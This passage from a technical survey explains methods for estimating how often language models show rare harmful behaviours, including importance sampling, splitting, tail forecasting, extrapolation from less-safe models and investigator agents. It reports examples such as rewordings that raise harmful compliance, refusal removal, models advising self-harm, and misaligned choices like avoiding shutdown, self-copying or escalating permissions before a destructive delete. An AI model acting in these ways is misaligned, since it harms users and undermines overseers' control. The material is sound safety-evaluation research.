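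They limit this in two ways. The first is blending the steered model's probabilities with the original's at every token, so the proposal can produce anything the original can. The second is steering only the opening of the response and letting the original model generate the rest. Tokens from the original model have a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. With the earlier 5% discrepancy, steering 20 tokens instead of 200 would give a weight of 2.8 instead of 28,500.

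To choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, the researchers test many combinations on a tenth of the questions. They keep the combination that gives the most probability to the harmful responses found, weighting each response by its probability under the original model. They then use this combination for every question.

Across the five models, estimates from 1,000 samples per question from the steered proposals generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to innocent questions. They used 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and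 its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison is weak for very rare behaviours. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples will contain only one on average, so the reference value is itself very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Among very rare behaviours, this keeps the questions where direct sampling found a harmful answer by chance and therefore overestimated the risk. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

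### How much the wording matters

Cheaper estimates allowed Angell and colleagues to test many versions of each question. They asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risks were:

| Model | Original question | Most harmful of the 25 rewordings |
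|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00020 | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so a check by direct sampling is more convincing. For each of 100 questions, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B.

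The low figures for the original questions are less certain. For another question, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm. A proposal that missed the most common kind of harmful answer would also give an estimate this low. Some rewordings also soften the request. One question asked for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop, and the rewording left out the trick. In such cases, the change in risk may come from the change in meaning as well as the change in wording.

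Since one wording says little about another, Angell and colleagues also estimated the risk over a whole set of questions. If F(τ) is the fraction of questions with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They measured F on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and it gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the random split could put rewordings of the same question on both sides. The measured 30% is also about 2,300 rewordings, too few to reveal much about a kind of question rarer than one in 2,300.

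### Training a proposal without examples

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, both to find the direction and to choose the settings. An auditor may have none for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100 million. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, and it can start before the behaviour has appeared.

The training needs a surrogate score that the software can calculate and improve even on responses that don't show the behaviour. If the behaviour is using the word "Sorceress" somewhere in a 50-token story, the surrogate is the log-probability that the model gives this word at each position, averaged over the story. Even when a story never uses the word, the score shows how close the model came to using it and in which direction to adjust the weights.

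Each round of training has three steps:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for differing from the original model's probabilities at each token.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights are too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

After training, the auditor freezes the copy and estimates the rate using fresh samples from it. The judge's yes-or-no verdict still defines the behaviour, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't change what the auditor is measuring.

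A surrogate that is too broad does less damage than one that is too narrow. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for the delete command alone would also favour harmless attempts without the permissions, which waste samples but get a weight of zero. A surrogate that favoured only one way of gaining the permissions could leave the other ways almost unsampled, and the penalty would not correct this.

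### Testing estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They calculated the true probabilities of these events very precisely by averaging a sum over about a million ordinary responses. For each response, they added up the probability that the model gave the token at each position until the token first appeared. Every response contributes to the average even if the token never appears in it, so the estimated error was about 1% for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

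The same shortcut makes importance sampling unnecessary for these events, but they are still useful for testing the method. Nobody has a similar shortcut for checking the method's estimates of how often a model gives harmful advice or takes destructive actions.

To score the estimates, Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate/true value)|

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time fails outright.

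They chose this measure because average squared relative error can make bad estimates look good. An underestimate, however severe, has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has one of about 9,800. In an early comparison, the estimates for one of the rarest tokens, with a probability of about one in 10 billion, were the most scattered, and nearly all were too low. Yet by squared error, that token showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling.

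The table gives the number of samples each method needed to reach a quantile log error of 1 on GPT-2 Small. The final column also includes the computing time for training the proposal. The first two rows are averages over ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples with Iterative Unalignment | Overall saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
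| One token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three rare-together words in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three rare-together words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the overall saving stayed above a factor of 800 at every plotted level of accuracy. For the three common words, training the proposal took about 60 times as much computation as sampling directly, so the method is worthwhile only for rare events.

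The savings were smaller when an event could happen in more ways. For example, three words can appear in six orders, and a good proposal has to cover all of them. Gemma-2 also needed more samples than GPT-2 Small for single tokens (1,445 compared with 349), which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to its larger vocabulary. In other tests, where a simple classifier decided whether a response was profane, the method reduced the number of samples needed in 44 of 47 cases. The true values in these tests came from counting profane responses among 512,000 direct samples, so the tests could not cover probabilities much below one in 10,000.

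### Copying promising responses

Weighted Ensemble is a form of splitting, which copies the most promising partial samples. It changes which partial responses the model continues, without changing the model itself. Researchers developed the method in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models.

Suppose an auditor starts 1,000 responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/1,000:

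1. The model writes the first few tokens of each response and then pauses.
2. The auditor sorts the partial responses into bins. Ten look promising and 990 do not, so the bins have total weights of 0.01 and 0.99.
3. The auditor fills each bin with 500 copies of its members, choosing them at random in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies. Each promising copy now has a weight of 0.00002.
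4. The model continues all 1,000. At the next pause, five of the promising copies look more promising still. Their total weight is 0.0001, and the auditor makes 500 copies of them with a weight of 0.0000002 each.
5. The model finishes the responses, and 50 of the 500 turn out to be harmful. Adding up their weights gives an estimate of 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

A thousand direct samples would have had only a 1% chance of including a harmful response. But the 50 harmful responses descend from at most five partial responses, so they share their openings and contain much less information than 50 independent examples would. If step 4 had happened to produce three promising copies instead of five, the estimate would probably have been 40% lower.

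The estimate is correct on average however the auditor chooses the bins, because copying never changes a bin's total weight. Poorly chosen bins only make the estimate noisier. The best bins would group partial responses by prefix value, the probability that a response will show the behaviour given the text so far, but nobody knows this probability in advance. The judge's score for the unfinished text is an obvious substitute, but it is not very informative after only a few tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore begin by grouping responses whose internal activations are similar and switch to the judge's score later.

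The first test used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The rare behaviour was writing a toxic story. For one prompt, its probability was about 1.2 in 100,000, estimated from a million direct samples. Each method used 14,336 samples per estimate, and the table summarises 40 repeated estimates.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Typical spread of one estimate |
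|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best version | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 |

Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference value. But that value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so the true probability could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, and all four averages fall within this range.

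The spread is more informative. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a spread of about 2.9, so the best version of Weighted Ensemble did as well as direct sampling would have with roughly twice as many samples. The other three methods did worse than direct sampling. These methods did return zero much less often, however. Direct sampling would have found no toxic story in about 84% of attempts, while the best version of Weighted Ensemble found none in about 3%.

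Liu and colleagues also estimated the probability of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate and 10,000 direct samples as the reference. In three categories of question, Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were within 14% to 26% of the reference, closer than those of the other two methods. In two of these categories, harmful answers had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, so direct sampling would have been about as precise. In the third, questions about illegal goods, the probability was 0.25%. The steered proposal's estimates for that category averaged more than twice the reference value, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers. With only five repeated estimates per method, these results are suggestive at best.

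### When the definition of harm changes

Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence for Weighted Ensemble comes from changing the definition of the behaviour after sampling. They set up each method to find stories above a high toxicity threshold, then used the same samples to estimate how often stories passed a lower one. The true probability at the lower threshold, based on about 300 examples, was 2.9 in 10,000.

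Weighted Ensemble's main versions came within about 2% of this. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.1 in 10,000 and the steered proposal gave 1.2, although both had been within 8% of the reference at the original threshold. Both had mostly sampled the more toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The missing fictional answers were the same kind of error, which could also affect an auditor who revises a harm policy and reuses old samples to save money.

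### Looking ahead while writing

Sequential Monte Carlo also copies some partial responses and discards others, but it gives each one a score instead of sorting them into bins. The score is hard to choose. Earlier versions for language models based it on the text so far or on a look a few tokens ahead, which doesn't help when the harm in a response appears only near the end.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) base the score on the final outcome. They point out that to sample harmful responses correctly, the partial responses at every stage must have the same distribution as the openings of harmful responses. They do if each opening's score is its prefix value, which the paper approximates by training a "twist function". If the next few tokens raise a partial response's twist tenfold, it gets ten times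 as many copies on average, each with a tenth of the weight.

A perfect twist function would make sampling unnecessary, since its value before the first token would equal the rate. In practice, training a twist function requires examples of the behaviour, and the rarity that makes the rate hard to measure also makes these examples scarce.

Yang and colleagues tried a version that needs no examples. It scores each partial response by averaging their surrogate over 20 short continuations. On ten single-token events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it was on average only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated copying left nearly all the samples descended from a few high-scoring openings, so most ways of reaching the token were lost. Selecting by a relevant score can therefore still discard the responses that matter, though this result doesn't show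 how a well-trained twist function would perform.

Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng combined twist functions with multilevel splitting in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026). Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu also use, raises a score threshold in stages and estimates the rate by multiplying the fractions of samples that pass each threshold. This could ease the shortage of examples, because responses that pass one threshold provide examples for reaching the next. The method needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the behaviour. A toxicity classifier may provide one, but a yes-or-no judge does not.

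### Rewriting whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took a method from physics that works on finished responses. It makes a chain of them, each a revision of the one before:

1. Start with any complete response.
2. Cut it at a random point and have the original model write a new ending.
3. If the new response has a higher score for the chosen behaviour, keep it. If its score is lower by d, keep it with probability e^(−λd), and otherwise go back to the old response.
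4. Repeat many thousands of times.

The number λ controls how strongly the chain favours high scores. When λ is 1, the chain accepts about 14% of revisions that lower the score by 2. The exact rule also accounts for changes in the response's length. In the long run, the chain visits each response with a frequency proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(λ × score).

Dividing by e^(λ × score) undoes the bias, but only up to an unknown constant for each value of λ. Dorman and colleagues therefore ran chains at ten values of λ in each direction and added 200,000 ordinary samples. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard technique in chemistry, then finds the constants that make all the sets of samples consistent with one another.

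They applied this to TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model, and measured the reading age of its stories and the log-probability of the text. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could detect. Nobody knows the true values of probabilities this small, so they checked whether the estimates stabilised as the chains got longer. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their whole value when the chains doubled in length, which suggests that these estimates are correct only to within about a factor of ten.

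Unexpectedly, stories in the chains with an extremely high reading age often repeated the same syllable dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu", because the reading-age formula counts long words as difficult. The model gave these texts fairly high probabilities, although its training data contained nothing like them. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a filter for repeated tokens could block them with little compute.

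Yang and colleagues later ran the method on five of their single-token events, where they knew the true probabilities, and gave it 38% more computing time than their own method.

| True probability | Rewriting whole responses | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
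| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every event and did not tune them, so better settings might have reached somewhat rarer tokens. Their test was also harder than measuring reading age, because reading age can rise a little with each revision, whereas a token is either present or absent. Dorman and colleagues had warned that behaviours of this kind would need a smoothly varying substitute score. Yang and colleagues used the token's average log-probability as that score, but this was not enough to make the token appear. They also warn that chains can pass the usual test of convergence, which checks whether separate chains agree, without having found the event.

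## Can the rate be extrapolated from conditions in which the behaviour is common?

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce a rare behaviour before they can estimate its rate. Extrapolation measures something more common and extends the trend. An auditor can extrapolate across queries, by testing a thousand and predicting how risky the riskiest of a million would be, or across models, by measuring the behaviour in less safe versions of a model and extending the trend to the model itself. Extrapolating across queries may avoid causing the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that importance sampling and splitting induce many failures by design, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

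### Forecasting the riskiest query

The elicitation probability of a query, which Angell and colleagues call the query's risk, is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. It can differ between queries even when every test response is harmless. Two queries may both get only refusals in testing, for example, though their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion.

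In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), since about one of them should exceed it. The test is too small to measure Q(1,000,000), so that value needs a forecast.

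The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, this largest value, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families of distribution. One family has an upper limit, another has a heavy tail in which huge values are fairly common, and the Gumbel family lies between them. In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, raising a threshold by a fixed amount always cuts the fraction of values above it by about the same factor.

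The method, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so that one in a million becomes −2.63 and one half becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
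4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, find the score there, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In the invented example below, the line has a = −8.0 and b = −25.6.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.34 | 0.000032 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.05 | 0.00042 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.76 | 0.0029 | Forecast |
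| 1,000,000 | −1.48 | 0.013 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by a quarter. A small error in this fraction has a large effect on the forecasts at the bottom of the table. The last forecast is 1.3%, but it would be 0.5% if −ln p shrank by 20% each time and 2.9% if −ln p shrank by 30%.

The theory doesn't determine which family elicitation probabilities belong to. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power rises. Loss is a negative log-probability, and keeping the best of many queries is a little like optimising, so −ln p for the riskiest query might follow the same pattern. They offer this as an intuition and test it with experiments.

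### How a few queries can dominate the average

If the line in the example described every query, and not only the riskiest ones, the average elicitation probability would be about 3 in 10 million. The table shows where that average comes from in a typical million queries.

| Queries, from least to most risky | Number | Share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 99% | 990,000 | 4% |
| Next 0.9% | 9,000 | 15% |
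| Next 0.09% | 900 | 30% |
| Next 0.009% | 90 | 28% |
| Highest 0.001% | 10 | 23% |

The 1,000 riskiest queries account for 81% of the rate. A test of 1,000 queries would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. Averaging over the test queries would therefore usually underestimate the rate, even if the auditor knew every elicitation probability exactly.

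Jones and colleagues allow for this when they forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of n queries once. They simulate a deployment, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries too rare for the test to cover. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. Ten million queries from the example would produce about three harmful responses on average and have a 95% chance of producing at least one, although the riskiest query would probably have an elicitation probability of only about 4%.

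### How accurate the forecasts were

The first set of tests concerned dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models were to respond with one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, or how likely they were to produce that sentence's most informative word when given the words before it.

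The second set concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The "queries" were 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model.

Most forecasts extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000 queries. The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

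| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: fraction of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

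The Gumbel-tail method did best in every comparison in the table, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

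The method underestimated the highest probability of dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An auditor may prefer overestimates to underestimates. The errors for misaligned actions are much smaller, partly because many of the probabilities were already high, which left little room for large errors on this scale. When no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error for the highest probability rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

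A fixed sentence is only one wording of the information, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that checked for a key term anywhere in the answer. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. This test could detect only elicitation probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred answers. The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues could estimate smaller ones. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory in their own prediction for unseen questions, but without fitting a tail.

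Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to decide whether to write attacks with a cheap model or an expensive one, given a fixed budget. They chose the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a hundredfold.

All these deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, because the researchers needed to know the right answer. They expect the method to work at larger scales, since the line needs to extend only a little further on a logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion, however, would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as the largest extrapolation they tested.

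### When the tail is not straight

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The test covered one narrow behaviour and one collection of prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that success on prompts written by a model will carry over to prompts written by people.

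They trace part of the error to chance. The highest of 1,000 test scores is, on average, rarer than one in 1,000, so treating it as a one-in-1,000 score makes the forecast too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A different rule for assigning rarities to the ten scores can remove this bias, but not the random variation.

Curvature causes another part of the error. The largest of many values from a bell curve tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of a bell curve is not straight on this plot. A straight line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points would put the one-in-a-million point 5.4 standard deviations above the average, but the correct figure is 4.8. A tail that curves the other way makes the forecast too low, which is more dangerous.

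Measuring the curvature takes far more than ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of the curve's fit, so that test would not have caught the mistake. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes at least 1,570 scores from each model's tail.

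A difference of that size would matter to a forecast. In the invented example, the straight line gives a one-in-a-million elicitation probability of 1.3%. A tail index of 0.1 beyond the one-in-1,000 point would raise that to 5%, and an index of −0.1 would lower it to 0.4%.

Zhou also found some support for a nearly straight tail. The toxicity scores first seemed to have very heavy tails, with tail indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, because the classifier's scores clustered just below their maximum of 1. Converting the scores to log-odds removed that ceiling, and the estimates for four models fell to between −0.18 and 0. The conversion to ψ removes the same ceiling. However, Zhou scored one response per prompt, and elicitation probabilities could have a different tail.

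Forecasting the results of repeating an attack many times raises a related problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some behaviours appeared on nearly every attempt and many others never appeared in 100 attempts, a pattern that no single curve of the usual kind could fit. The paper added a separate group of behaviours with a probability of exactly zero. But a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would also go unseen in 100 attempts 99% of the time, so the data can hardly distinguish it from a behaviour that never happens, even though it would happen about 100 times in a million attempts.

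### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer usually has versions of a model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. Logit Path Extrapolation uses one of these to estimate how often the safer model complies with a particular request. At every token, it blends the two models' logits:

blended logit = α × (safer model's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logit).

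When α is 1, the blend is the safer model, and when α is 0, it is the less safe one. The procedure is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until at least half of them comply.
2. Turn round and move back towards 1, sampling up to 100 responses at each step. Stop when none of them comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend it to α = 1.

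Suppose a blend complies 40% of the time at α = 0.5, 8% at 0.6 and 1.6% at 0.7. The rate falls fivefold with each step of 0.1, so extrapolating to the safer model (α = 1) gives an estimate of about one in 8,000, although no blend in the fit had a rate below one in 100.

We would expect a straight line if compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, because each step in α would then change the log-odds, and so the log-probability of a rare outcome, by about the same amount. A full response involves many tokens and many possible wordings, so for real behaviours the straight line is only an empirical pattern. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* uses a similar formula to exaggerate the difference between two models, which makes rare behaviours more frequent but doesn't estimate their rates.

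Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen3-4B and a copy that lacks the internal direction responsible for refusals. The task was to take harmful requests that the original model had refused in all of 100 samples and predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling did.

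The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting requests into riskier and safer ones. A method whose estimates were all ten times too low would sort them equally well, so the figure is little evidence of how accurate the estimated rates are. The reference samples also provided little information about rates below one in 100,000. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged importance sampling, because the proposal was the altered copy at full strength, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use.

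The method's developers acknowledge that it needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line trend may not hold elsewhere. The trend could fail if the two models misbehave in different ways. In the previous section's example, the original model presents most of its rare harmful answers as fiction. If the less safe model nearly always answers bluntly, the auditor would extend the trend in blunt answers and miss most of the true rate, as with the nearly blind proposal.

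### Failures that leave no trace in the trend

Anthropic compares its forecasts to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which shallow measurements would miss. Similarly, a forecast could miss a rare kind of query that causes harm through a different mechanism from the queries it was based on.

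Suppose that one query in 100,000 is in an unusual format that safety training missed, and that these queries get a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of containing none of them. The forecast for the riskiest of a million queries would then still be 1.3%, but the true figure would be 90%. The true average rate would be about 30 times higher than the fitted line implies.

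Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can solve this problem if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They propose instead to train the model until forecasts from small samples match its worst results in larger ones. They tested this on a model that had to keep a password secret, where the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts and were usually missing from the test set of 44. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. In a similar set-up, training without a safeguard against raising the risk made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

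A change in the mix of users can also invalidate a forecast, and Jones and colleagues assume no such change. Some changes are easy to handle. If every risky query in the invented example became ten times as common, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would be about as risky as the riskiest of a million had been, which raises the forecast from 0.29% to 1.3%. A new kind of query is harder to handle, because its elicitation probability may be far from the old line. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two score distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

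Direct estimates can partly check the extrapolation. Eshra and colleagues reach the tail in stages, so they can detect a bend that a straight-line fit would miss, at least on the paths their search follows. Parulekar and Liu regard forecasting and direct estimation as complementary, because better estimates of individual elicitation probabilities would improve the scores used in the fit.

Neither kind of extrapolation is likely to reveal a trigger phrase that is missing from the test set. The highest scores on ordinary queries may reflect only the model's ordinary failures, and blending in a less safe model changes how the model responds to a prompt but does not add the phrase to the prompt.

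## How do auditors find examples, and are the examples typical?

Extrapolation can warn that a failure will happen without showing what it looks like. To get an example, an auditor usually has to make the behaviour more common, either by searching for prompts that bring it out or by altering the model. Both approaches can turn up behaviours that ordinary testing misses, but the examples may not resemble the cases that users would meet. Auditors can make three different claims on the basis of such examples, and each needs different evidence:

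| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | An example from the unaltered model |
| It occurs at least this often | A count or a calculated minimum, for stated inputs and sampling settings |
| It usually happens this way | Examples in the same proportions as in ordinary use |

An example from an altered model is weak evidence even that the behaviour is possible, because the original model could in principle write almost any text. The example becomes informative when the original model also produces the behaviour, or when the auditor calculates how likely the original was to produce it.

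### Training a model to search

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, trains language models called investigator agents to write prompts that make another model, the target, behave in a specified way. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. In its simplest form, the investigator writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded.

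This doesn't work when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one prompt gives the behaviour a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. A thousand responses to each will almost certainly contain no examples, so both prompts earn a reward of zero and the investigator can't learn that the first is a thousand times better.

In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce describes a remedy called the propensity bound. It takes responses from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a smoother reward. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, give a version for behaviours that are either present or absent. For a fixed prompt, if P and r are the target's and the proposal's probabilities of showing the behaviour, and p(y) and q(y) are their probabilities of writing a response y, then

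ln P ≥ ln r + average of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)],

where the average runs over the proposal's responses that show the behaviour.

The right-hand side of the propensity bound is a lower bound because it averages the logarithms of the ratios p(y)/q(y), and an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Averaging the ratios themselves and multiplying by r, as in importance sampling, would give P exactly, provided the proposal can produce every relevant response. The bound is exact only if the proposal and the target divide their probability among the relevant responses in the same way.

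If the shortfall is 2 for both prompts in the example, the bound is about −15.8 for the better prompt and −22.7 for the worse one. The investigator can tell them apart even though the target has never shown the behaviour in response to either. The comparison is less reliable if the shortfalls differ, because a prompt can score higher just because the proposal imitates the target better on it. The guarantee also holds only for exact averages, so an estimate from a few responses can exceed the true value by chance.

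Transluce published the method in June 2025 in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators worked on Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. Schwettmann describes one case in which Qwen advised a simulated user in distress to injure themselves.

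These results show that the behaviour is possible, and the bound can give a minimum rate for a given prompt. Neither gives the rate in ordinary use, and Schwettmann points out that the method does not estimate how likely the situations are in the real world. If the bound for a kind of prompt is one in 1,000 and that kind makes up one in ten million conversations, the bound guarantees a rate of only one in ten billion.

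*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue from Transluce, collects more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models. One search evolved prompts with access to the model's internals, and another generated and tested prompts in large numbers. Transluce then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern led to the behaviour. The new samples are useful because they correct for prompts that produced the behaviour only by chance during the search. The estimated rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%.

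### Searching for kinds of query

A prompt that a search has tuned word by word may never occur again. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of query, such as "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs." If a category tends to cause bad answers, users are likely to run into the problem with their own wording.

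To score a category, the method does the following:

1. A language model trained on real queries writes a description of a category.
2. Another model writes several realistic queries that fit the description.
3. The target model answers them.
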